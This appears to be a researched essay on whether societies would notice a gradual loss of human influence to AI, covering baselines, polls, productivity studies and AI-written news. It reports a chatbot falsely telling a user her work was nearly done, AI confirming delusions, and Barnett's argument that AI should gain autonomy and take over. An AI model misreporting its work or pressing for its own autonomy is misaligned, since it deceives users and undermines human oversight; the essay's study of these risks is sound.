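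An earlier review, *Shifting Gears for the Use of the Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (Guerrero-Gatica, Aliste and Simonetti, 2019), was more sceptical and called the empirical evidence "relatively weak". It found 152 publications on the subject, but only 48 added new data and only 8 included both people's perceptions and measurements of the species. In those eight, perceptions declined significantly from old to young, while the biological data showed no significant overall decline. The reviewers suspect this is because researchers often measured a wider range of species than they asked people about. The two reviews are compatible, because differences between age groups can be common even if few researchers have matched them to a measured change.

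The effect also seems to depend on what information newcomers have. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) reports evidence of it in the British public's perceptions of birds. But *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* (Jones, Turvey and Papworth, 2021) found no significant effect of experience among 44 people who manage, monitor or set targets for birds in England. Veterans and newcomers gave similar estimates of the birds' present and maximum numbers, and proposed similar targets. The sample was small, but the researchers calculated that any effect a larger one might reveal would make little practical difference. One plausible reason is that people in this work read bird counts, which can teach newcomers what veterans learned by watching.

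Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, surveyed 1,018 people about Qunli New Town, a recently built-up part of Harbin, China. Nature there had declined and then partly recovered. The river had 79 fish species in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 by 2020. Most respondents correctly judged how green space, water quality and fish had changed. People who had known the area longer knew more about it, but age made no significant difference.

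Gao and colleagues interviewed a 22-year-old student who knew about the old grassland, bungalows and factories because a classmate's family had come from there. Evidently, knowledge can outlast direct experience if people talk to each other. But some respondents who had been around before the recovery said that things had simply improved, which the researchers class as personal amnesia. The result about experience is the most useful one for an organisation, because a 50-year-old who joined a ministry last month is as new to it as a 22-year-old who joined on the same day.

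### A model of turnover

A simple model shows how much of a loss the members of a group can have seen for themselves. Suppose that everyone stays for $T$ years, that people join at a steady rate, and that human influence falls by $d$ points a year. Someone who joined $s$ years ago has witnessed a loss of $ds$. Once the decline has lasted at least $T$ years, the average member has been there for half of $T$, so the average loss that members have witnessed is

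$$\bar{W} = \frac{dT}{2}.$$

This formula does not include the total loss, so with $d = 1$ and a 40-year working life, the average worker has witnessed a loss of 20 points, whether the total has reached 50 points or 90. In an organisation where people stay for eight years, the average is only 4 points.

Whether anyone raises the alarm also depends on how far back the longest memories go. Suppose people raise it once they have personally seen a loss of 10 points. In the 40-year profession, three-quarters of the members have seen at least that much. In the eight-year organisation nobody will, because even someone about to leave has seen a loss of only 8 points.

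Real careers are less regular, which makes the loss easier to notice. If people leave the organisation at random after an average of eight years, a few stay for decades, and the average witnessed loss doubles from 4 points to 8. The model also assumes that members remember everything and tell each other nothing. Stories and records would make newcomers better informed than it predicts, but forgetting would make members less aware of the loss. If people's sense of normal lags only a few years behind events, as Moore and colleagues found for weather, a veteran who has witnessed a loss of 40 points may feel only the last few, though unlike a newcomer she can still describe the rest if asked.

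### Whether AI moves too fast for this

The declines in the Gulf of California and Key West took about half a century or longer. If people lost most of their influence to AI within 10 or 20 years, most adults who had known the earlier state would still be alive to describe it.

The model can put numbers on this objection. Let $t$ be the number of years since the decline began. While $t$ is less than $T$, a fraction $1 - t/T$ of the members were there from the start and have seen the whole loss. The others joined at various times since then and have seen half of it on average. The average member has therefore witnessed this share of the total:

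$$\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{T} = 1-\frac{t}{2T}.$$

After $t$ passes $T$, the share is $T/(2t)$. The table counts adult life as 60 years.

| Group | Years people stay | There from the start, after 10 years | There from the start, after 20 years | Share of loss witnessed, after 10 years | Share of loss witnessed, after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 60 | 83% | 67% | 92% | 83% |
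| A profession | 40 | 75% | 50% | 88% | 75% |
| An organisation | 8 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 20% |

The objection is strong for the public as a whole. Two-thirds of adults would remember the starting point even after 20 years, so generational replacement alone could not keep voters from noticing a loss that fast. Anyone who still expects generational replacement to matter has to explain why those memories would be missing where they are needed, and there are at least four possible explanations.

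Staff turnover is the most direct way this happens. Influence over a law or a front page is exercised inside ministries and newsrooms, where the last row of the table applies. A voter may remember 2025 well without having known how a ministry made its decisions. The support for this is indirect, consisting of the arithmetic above and the finding from Harbin that knowledge of a place depends on time spent there. Turnover also disperses knowledge without destroying it. An old fisher's knowledge may die with him, but a journalist can phone a former official if somebody realises there is something to ask about.

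A trade may also stop training juniors because AI does the work they used to learn on. If a profession with 40-year careers stopped recruiting when the decline began, after 20 years everyone still in it would remember the starting point, whereas only half would if it had kept recruiting. After 40 years, nobody would be left. Surveys of the profession would therefore show no loss of memory until shortly before its last members retired.

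The nearest evidence concerns people who already had the skills. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) cites a year-long study in which cancer specialists at first became more productive with AI but gradually lost expertise. If that result holds up, experts can lose skill much faster than a profession replaces its members. But it doesn't follow that these specialists, or the juniors after them, think differently about what doctors used to do. The paper also warns that AI may hinder people from acquiring skills at all, and that faster work may raise expectations until AI becomes a practical necessity. A junior who arrived after that point might take the new pace for granted and consider a colleague who works without AI unacceptably slow.

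Students who began a four-year degree in autumn 2022 had access to ChatGPT from their first term and graduated in 2026, so newcomers who have never worked without AI are already arriving. This doesn't establish that their baseline has moved. To meet Papworth's conditions, researchers would have to compare these students' picture of how people used to study and work with that of older graduates, and then compare both with records from the time. The students' picture might be accurate, since they can learn about the past from parents, teachers and old films.

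New AI models are also newcomers. A model that has learned mostly from text written since AI became common might describe AI-drafted laws as the normal way governments work, and pass that standard on to people who ask. *Alignment Myopia* reports a related speculation, that people who get answers on demand may contribute less to the shared knowledge that both people and AI systems depend on. For now, this reply is the most conjectural of the four. New models normally learn from old text too, which gives them better access to the past than most recruits have, and developers could train one on old text alone.

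Younger people also have to believe what older people remember. Over generations, people may stop believing anecdotes about how plentiful fish once were, and they have some reason to be wary, because older people sometimes misremember. A 55-year-old official who tells younger colleagues that ministers used to argue over every clause may sound merely nostalgic, but she would be more convincing if she could show them the old drafts.

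### When a changed standard is a mistake

A young fisher who thinks groupers were always rare is wrong about the past, but if he knows they were once common and doesn't care, he has made no factual mistake, though others may deplore his attitude. Newcomers to a world run largely by AI could likewise be unaware of how much people used to decide, or they could know and be glad to be rid of the work, just as few people now regret that clerks no longer copy letters by hand. An accurate account of the past might even make AI look better, if it included officials who took bribes or lost people's files.

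People sometimes stop wanting something because they can't have it, without noticing that this is the reason. Philosophers and economists have studied this suspect kind of contentment under the name of adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) illustrates it with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster contrasted this with learning, in which someone changes her mind after experiencing the alternatives. One way to tell the two apart is to make the lost option available again. If the fox wants the grapes as soon as he can reach them, his earlier indifference didn't come from learning.

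A ministry could run a similar test on officials who say they prefer AI's drafts by giving them the time and training to write a regulation themselves. But the fable fits veterans better than newcomers, who never wanted to write regulations themselves and so have no disappointment to explain away.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting deprivation often learn to want little, which makes their satisfaction a poor measure of how well they are doing. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which widows complained of bad health far less often than widowers did, although widows were an especially deprived group. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who lacked reliable clean water and did not protest until a government programme showed them that life could be otherwise. These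 women are closer to the newcomer's position than the widows are, because they had known nothing else.

Nussbaum therefore judges societies against a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, whatever people say they want. Her list includes taking an effective part in the political choices that govern one's life. By that standard, a population without political influence lacks something important even if nobody in it minds. But somebody has to write the list, and may then overrule people who have thought carefully and disagree. Overruling them is harder to justify when they are rich and healthy. Sen and Nussbaum could point to illness and hunger as evidence that contentment was misleading, but people who had lost only their relative influence might show no such signs.

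Some people would welcome a loss of relative influence under the right conditions. Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which people's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making shrinks but nobody robs or attacks them. He uses the same example of aristocrats as Duvenaud but is more cheerful about it, because many of them prospered by investing in industry and most other people gained. Barnett leans towards a utilitarianism that counts everyone's preferences, and he thinks advanced AI systems may well have preferences that matter morally. He compares them to children, whose parents accept that they will grow up and take over the world, and sees no reason to refuse a sufficiently sophisticated mind the same freedom merely because it isn't biological.

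The comparison with the aristocracy's decline depends on who gains. Most people now approve of that decline because other human beings benefited, and a duke's great-grandson who doesn't miss the family's control of a parliamentary seat has arguably learned something. If AI systems have no interests, they can't benefit in the same way. Lukas Finnveden, replying to Barnett's post, questioned whether independent AI systems would share in the wealth at all. He argued that workers took their share from the aristocrats by earning wages, but developers could copy AI systems so cheaply that competition would push the systems' wages down to subsistence.

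Barnett also put his case to Kulveit and colleagues in the comments under a forum post of their paper. Ian Turner asked there what people would have left to trade once machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that they would own land, businesses and investments, and could live on these as pensioners do. He said the law would protect them, just as it protects any individual today against the greater combined power of everyone else. Turner doubted that chimpanzees could have set up laws to keep humans out of their habitat. He also expected AI systems to earn better returns on capital than people, and so eventually to own nearly all of it.

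Turner's doubts bear on whether people would notice disempowerment, as well as on its ethics. Even if Barnett is right that the peaceful kind could be good, people would still need to know which kind they were experiencing, and the early stages might look the same. Pensioners can rely on the law partly because governments still need people. A generation that had never seen a government need people might not realise that this need had once helped protect property.

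Asking people whether they mind raises a further difficulty. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture differs from the economy and the state because it is where people form the values they use to govern both. If AI distorts culture, the paper argues, it will distort politics and then regulation, which will speed up the adoption of AI and distort culture further. The paper is more confident than its evidence warrants. For example, it cites a single work from 2014 for its claim that recommendation algorithms have already shifted election outcomes, and for several other large effects. But the basic point doesn't depend on elections. If AI has helped to form a newcomer's idea of a good life, her approval of AI's role is weak evidence that the role is good.

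That can't be a reason to dismiss her, since parents, schools, churches and advertisers helped form everyone else's values, including those of people who remember life before AI. A survey could at least ask newcomers what they believe people used to decide for themselves, and whether they are content with what people decide now. Someone who is content because she thinks ministers never wrote their own laws may change her mind when she sees their old drafts. If she knows the history and is still content, better information will not change her mind, so her critics will need an argument about what people ought to value.

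## What people notice so far about AI's effects

Chatbots have been widely used since late 2022, long enough for researchers to compare some of what users believe about how AI affects them with how it does affect them. Users often misjudge these effects, usually in AI's favour, yet most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. It isn't obvious that either people's judgments of AI's effect on themselves or their worries about its effect on society help them notice whether they are losing influence.

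### How well people judge their own work

Researchers can check programmers' impressions of how AI affects their speed by timing their work with and without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they already knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer when AI was allowed.

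The times came from the programmers' own reports on each task, so they had written down the figures that contradicted their impression. But they had nothing to compare those figures with, because nobody does the same task twice, and someone using AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it. Outside experts guessed no better. Economists predicted a time saving of 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

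The tools in that trial date from the first half of 2025, and the programmers' belief is probably closer to the truth now. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI and that 47 new recruits took 4% less, though both results are also consistent with no effect. METR thinks the real savings are probably larger but calls the data unreliable, because more programmers now refused to work without AI, even on only half their tasks and for $50 an hour. One programmer compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI.

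These refusals to work without AI matter more for noticing a slow change than the new estimates of speed do. METR could correct people's impressions in 2025 only because programmers were still willing to do half their tasks without AI. As more of them refuse, it becomes harder to compare work done with and without it.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI had tripled their speed, and on three differently worded questions the median gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 times to twice. They recalled a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025, although Becker and colleagues were measuring a slowdown in another group at about that time. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, which METR tentatively attributes to their knowing how far off earlier self-estimates had been. Only about 2% of the people METR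 emailed replied, so the sample is far from random. If METR's explanation is right, people can judge their own gains more soberly once they have seen a measurement that contradicts such estimates.

Doctors face a similar difficulty with their own skills. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss of skill. It also notes that the Polish researchers didn't assign doctors at random, so a change in the patients or the season might explain the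 drop.

Even if the drop was real, no doctor could have detected it from personal experience. The 19 doctors performed 648 unaided colonoscopies in the later period, about 34 each. At the old rate, a typical doctor would have found adenomas in about ten patients, and at the new rate in about eight, but luck alone commonly moves a count like that by two or three. The researchers could see the drop because they pooled everyone's records.

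A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often a procedure found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. For less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so their results are weak evidence. But the experienced group's results are hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the Polish estimate, at least if the two ways of counting are comparable. Whether AI erodes doctors' skills is therefore unsettled,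 and the doctors' own impressions are unlikely to settle it.

### Conversations that users liked

It is harder to check whether people's beliefs and choices are still their own. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, attempted it with 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that

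1. the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
2. the person's value judgements are inauthentic to his or her values, or
3. the person's actions are misaligned with those values.

In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might pressure her, without her realising, into ranking economic needs above nature. Or she might know what lives there and want to protect it, but run short of time and submit an AI-written public comment that misstates her view.

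A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these distortions. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation counted as severe if the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information, if the user systematically left moral judgements to the AI, or if the user handed over decisions in many parts of life.

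Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common kind, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. If a large chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, as the researchers assume, the most common kind would appear in 76,000 of them. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software.

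In a few conversations, the user's own words suggested that the harm had actually happened, with signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Users who had sent an AI-drafted message to a partner or relative often regretted it, and some said it hadn't sounded like them. Most of those who had adopted a false belief, such as that spies were following them, kept believing it. This difference is partly due to the method, which counted regret as a sign of a distorted action. It also makes sense because a partner who reacts badly to a message gives the sender feedback, while someone who believes in a conspiracy may treat each new event as confirmation.

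The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it. Users also brought more personal matters to Claude, but that doesn't fully explain the rise either, because the share also rose within those subjects. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as Claude made fewer obvious mistakes, users may have rated fewer conversations to complain about them, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the rated ones. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know which of these mattered most.

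Users gave a thumbs up to flagged conversations more often than to conversations in general, for all three kinds of distortion. They also did so more often when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief, but much less often when there were signs of an action they might regret. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how users would have rated a less accommodating reply. Some users may like to defer. But if users had noticed the distortions and disliked them, the ratings ought to have been lower.

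The severity ratings also call for some caution. The stronger Claude model came within one level of human raters over 95% of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the scale has only four levels. Anthropic, which supplied the conversations and employs two of the four authors, has an interest in low rates. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, helped write the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, so they might lean the other way. All four published their prompts so that other companies can repeat the analysis.

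The study also measures something narrower than influence over institutions. Under its definition, losing a skill isn't disempowering in itself, just as forgetting how to navigate by the stars doesn't disempower someone with GPS. An official who can no longer write a regulation unaided might count as fully empowered if the AI's drafts matched her values. Sharma and colleagues still suggest a connection between the two. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win while producing work that departs from their human members' values, institutions could drift away from what people want while people still appear to run them.

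A person can also get an accurate belief from AI without realising how much the AI contributed. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines belief offloading as using an outside resource, deliberately or not, to form, keep or revise a belief. By the paper's criteria, someone offloads a belief onto AI if she adopts it partly because of what the AI wrote, acts on it, and keeps reasoning and acting in line with it afterwards. She can meet the first condition and still feel that she made up her own mind, because that condition concerns only what caused the belief.

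In one hypothetical example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. He keeps shopping there, other people come to see him as posh, and eventually he sees himself that way too. Months later, a friend may mention that most of their circle shops at Aldi, which is cheaper. She can correct him because she didn't ask the same chatbot.

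The paper is conceptual and contains no measurements, and a newspaper column could also meet all three conditions. AI may differ from a column mainly in scale. Millions of people consult the same few models, so an update to one model could move many people's beliefs in the same direction and leave them with fewer friends who had heard something else. Experiments in which AI writing tools shifted their users' opinions give this idea some support.

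*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, conducted through diaries, interviews and home visits in 2025. Several of the researchers work at Google, which sells such systems. Most participants felt that AI had made them more capable, and serious mistakes didn't put them off. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. After repeated messages that the work was nearly done, it failed ten hours before the meeting. She had to make the slides herself but kept using the chatbot.

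The same people were mostly sceptical about AI's effect on society, and few felt better able to shape large institutions. A German participant said she felt powerless and thought nothing she did would stop it. The participants had all built AI into their daily lives, so they don't represent everyone, but they show that someone can feel personally confident and still worry about society. They had no plans to use AI less.

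### What the polls ask

American polls often show worry about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026. Asked about the pace of AI's development, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too fast". About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

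Other pollsters got similar answers from slightly different questions. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% gave that answer in a survey from 17 to 23 February, and 16% were not sure. YouGov (2026) found that 71% said "too fast" in a poll from 9 to 11 May. In March, a slight majority in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

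The public as a whole is more pessimistic about AI's personal effects than the enthusiasts whom Beacock and colleagues visited. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), more adults predicted a negative effect than a positive one, both on themselves and on society. The survey therefore doesn't support the claim that Americans in general think AI is good for them and bad for everyone else.

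Pew Research Center (2026) has asked people since 2021 how they feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", with slightly different wording in the first year. This is the most useful series for judging whether people are noticing a change. The table leaves out the few people who didn't answer.

| Survey | More excited than concerned | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited |
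|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 38% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 10% | 52% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 51% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 52% | 37% |

Concern jumped in the months after ChatGPT appeared, then hardly changed for three years while AI became vastly more capable and far more people used it. This pattern would occur if people's standard of comparison shifted as AI changed. But people could equally have made up their minds in 2023 and seen no reason to change them, and answers to the question can't show whether someone moved from mild concern to alarm. Expectations about work did shift, with the share who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rising from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

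If young adults were already taking AI for granted, they would probably worry about it less than older people do. There are faint signs of this. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 28% of adults under 45 thought AI was moving at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults, and CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely to expect job losses. But Quinnipiac found that Generation Z, its youngest adult group, was the most pessimistic about jobs. None of these polls covered what young people think life was like before AI, which is needed to tell whether they take it for granted.

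Some survey questions also create part of the worry they measure. *Focus Poll* (2026), by the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies, told people that an AI executive had warned of losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, then asked how this made them feel about AI. Fear was the most common response. A smaller share felt resigned and thought the process had already gone too far to stop. That result is more interesting because the question hadn't suggested it.

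The press has covered the subject heavily. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and that the data centres behind AI had become an issue in major election races. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development* describes an "AI hate wave" as communities fight back. The Associated Press's *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reports that the executives' calls for a slowdown intensified debate about whether AI could endanger humanity.

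Gradual disempowerment itself has had less attention. The CBS News article about it quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem", but 21 months after the first paper, the headline was still written for readers who had never heard of the idea. The article also had outside help, as its reporter was on a fellowship from a nonprofit that supports journalism about AI.

### The case that people would notice

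Individuals may judge their own position poorly, but a society has other ways to assess it that don't all depend on the same people or methods.

People who lose their jobs have good reason to protest. In October 2024, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days, partly to keep automated machinery out of the ports. They noticed the threat well before the machines replaced them. A union can also notice patterns that no single worker could, because it collects its members' experiences, much as the Polish researchers pooled their doctors' records.

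Rivals have reason to expose each other's reliance on AI. Sharma and colleagues mention signs that members of Britain's House of Commons have used AI to write speeches. In September 2025 the MP Tom Tugendhat mocked colleagues in the chamber for beginning their speeches with "I rise to speak", which he took to be an Americanism from ChatGPT. An opposition party could gain by revealing that a minister merely signs what AI drafts, and a newspaper by revealing that its competitor has no human editors.

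Shocks can interrupt even habits that suit everyone. When a strike closed part of the London Underground in February 2014, many commuters had to find another route to work. The economists Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems found that about one in twenty stayed with the new route, apparently because it was better and they had never tried it. Similarly, if an AI service had a long outage, a ministry could find out within a day how much its staff can still do without it.

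Measurement can reveal trends that nobody can feel. In 1958 the chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Its concentration was increasing by less than one part per million a year and varied by about six parts per million with the seasons, but within a few years his measurements clearly showed the upward trend. METR's first trial was a smaller success of the same kind, revealing a widespread mistake about AI within months.

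This is a strong case, mainly because the four routes have little in common. A strike, a rival's jibe, a breakdown and a gas analyser are unlikely to fail for the same reason, and only one needs to work. AI's fast progress also helps, because it gives people less time to get used to the changes.

However, each of these routes might fail to reveal gradual disempowerment. If a ministry lets AI take over the work of officials as they retire, nobody is dismissed, and the people who lose out are young people who are never hired and have no union. Rivals stop exposing a practice once they all depend on it. A late shock may show only that nobody remembers how to do the work without AI, and the ministry may respond by buying a second AI system as a backup. Keeling measured a physical quantity, whereas human influence has no unit, although labour's share of income might serve as a proxy for part of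 it. Carbon dioxide has also kept rising for more than six decades since he detected the trend, so detecting it was not enough to stop it.

### People who follow the argument and look away

In his February 2025 essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Jan Kulveit, first author of the 2025 paper, recalls discussing the scenario with thoughtful people who could follow other arguments about dangerous AI. Many of them avoided this one in similar ways.

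Kulveit calls one of these responses a shell game, after the trick in which a swindler keeps moving a ball between cups. When he argued that people would lose their economic power, some listeners replied that the state would tax AI companies and share out the money. When he asked why the state would still serve people who no longer worked or paid taxes, they pointed to culture or another institution. Each institution looked safe while the conversation was about another one, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same pressures act on all of them at once. Other people flinched, as he puts it, and turned to a more familiar topic, and some left the problem for future AI systems to solve.

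If he is right, people can fail to notice even when they have all the evidence and understand each part of it. But his testimony is anecdotal. He gives no count of these conversations, and he is not a neutral judge of whether people had good reason to resist his argument. A person who changes the subject may just be unconvinced. Pointing to another institution can also be a fair answer, since parliaments did restrict child labour when factories would not. One way to tell a fair answer from a shell game is to ask why the second institution would still need people, and see whether the other person has a reply.

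### Whether worry counts as noticing

These polls covered AI's pace, people's feelings, jobs and the government's priorities, but none included a question about whether people had lost influence. The AP-NORC question on human control comes closest, but someone can think human control is very important without believing that any of it has been lost. Many respondents may also have pictured a single powerful system escaping its makers, which is how Ortutay and Sanders explain the concern.

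A steady level of worry also carries little information about when a loss begins. Let $W$ mean that most people are worried about AI, and let $L$ mean that human influence is really falling. How far $W$ should raise anyone's confidence in $L$ depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(W \mid L)}{P(W \mid \text{not } L)}.$$

People also have other reasons to worry, such as their privacy and their jobs, so both probabilities are high. If they were 0.95 and 0.85, the ratio would be about 1.1, and someone who had thought $L$ as likely as not would move only to 53%. These numbers are invented, but a majority was already more concerned than excited in the summer of 2023, when institutions had handed over very little to AI. Since that concern has now lasted three years, people can't use it to tell when disempowerment starts.

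Public worry could still help, because worried people might support laws that preserve human decisions, or fund measurements that would show whether people are losing influence. Opponents of data centres can slow AI down without a theory of gradual disempowerment. But people who want protection from a different danger may accept a remedy that does nothing about disempowerment. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, fears that self-driving lorries will take his job. An income funded by taxes on AI companies would give him less to fear, and pollsters would probably record less concern, but it wouldn't restore any of his influence.

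## How society's picture of itself comes to pass through AI

A truck driver knows whether he still has a job, but he can't see for himself how many other drivers have lost theirs, how ministries write regulations or what most people think about either. He depends on reporters, pollsters, statisticians and researchers to tell him. They now use AI to sort, summarise and write up their material, and he may use AI to read what they publish. If the resulting picture is false, people could misjudge a loss of influence even if they were paying close attention.

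### Control without working sensors

A government can keep all its legal powers and still lose control of events because it no longer knows what is going on. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Among other things, this requires a control loop that senses the surroundings, decides what to do, and intervenes. Sensing fails when readings are distorted, too coarse or too late, or when they stop altogether. Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

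A family whose thermometer is stuck at 20°C still owns the boiler and can turn it up at any time. If the house gets cold, they will eventually feel it. People who are losing influence may feel nothing comparable, so they depend more on measurements of their influence.

A sensor whose error grows is worse than one with a constant error. Let $L$ be the influence people have really lost, and $g$ the fraction of that loss that shows up in news, surveys and statistics, so that the reported loss is

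$$R = gL.$$

If $g$ stays at 0.5, people see only half the loss, but they still see it growing. If $L$ doubles from 10 points to 20 while $g$ halves from 0.8 to 0.4, the reported loss is 8 points both times, so people see no change. Nobody has measured $g$, and AI could also raise it by making evidence easier to find.

AI can make a channel misleading in at least four ways:

1. **Plain error.** The system states something false.
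2. **Omission.** A summary is accurate but leaves out something that matters.
3. **Steering.** An owner or a government makes the system favour certain answers.
4. **Shared habits.** Many texts acquire the same phrasing and emphasis because the same few models helped to write them.

A reader can catch an error by checking the fact, and an omission by reading the original. Steering and shared habits are harder to catch because each answer may look reasonable by itself, and the pattern appears only across many answers.

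### News and search

Few people rely on chatbots for news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), only 1% of people in its international survey call AI their main source, and 10% use chatbots for news every week, up from 7% in 2025. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, notes that this last figure isn't rising in the UK or the US. But Ponsford (2026), in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, reports a much higher figure from the media regulator Ofcom, so the estimate probably depends on what a survey counts as using AI.

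Many more people come across AI without choosing to. Google's AI Overviews, the written answers above its search results, reach over 2 billion users. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Half of the searches were about sport, so the overall share is weak evidence of how often people get an AI-written account of public affairs.

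A search engine lists documents and leaves people to decide which to believe. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that a generated answer merges those documents into one fluent text, so people can skip that decision. Their broader claim that language models merely continue patterns of text is contentious, but their point about generated answers doesn't depend on it.

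Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and had software compare each one with the cited pages. They found that 11.0% lacked support. The sources contradicted or disagreed about 4.1%, and didn't address another 7.0%. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found much less support in medical overviews. After correcting for an AI checker that was stricter than people, it estimates that the cited text supported only 56.7% of the statements that could be scored, with a margin of about 12 points either way. The studies differed in method as well as subject, since the medical study tested statements against the citations attached to them, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited. An unsupported claim may still be true, but a reader who follows the citations will quite often fail to find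 support for what the overview says.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested chatbots more directly. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, all EBU members, put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025 and found a significant problem in 45%. Poor sourcing was the most common (31% of answers), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

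The 45% counts correct answers with bad links as well as false answers. Gemini raised the average, with problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other chatbots. The broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and they had asked the chatbots to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible. In the BBC's ratings, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37% in this one, and the companies have since released much better models. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 results.

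Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, a typical case of plain error because the toll kept changing. They found such problems in 38% of answers to "Is climate change getting better?", but in only 14% of answers about where Elon Musk comes from. A question about whether people are losing influence would be much more like the climate question, because a good answer needs context and has to separate evidence from opinion.

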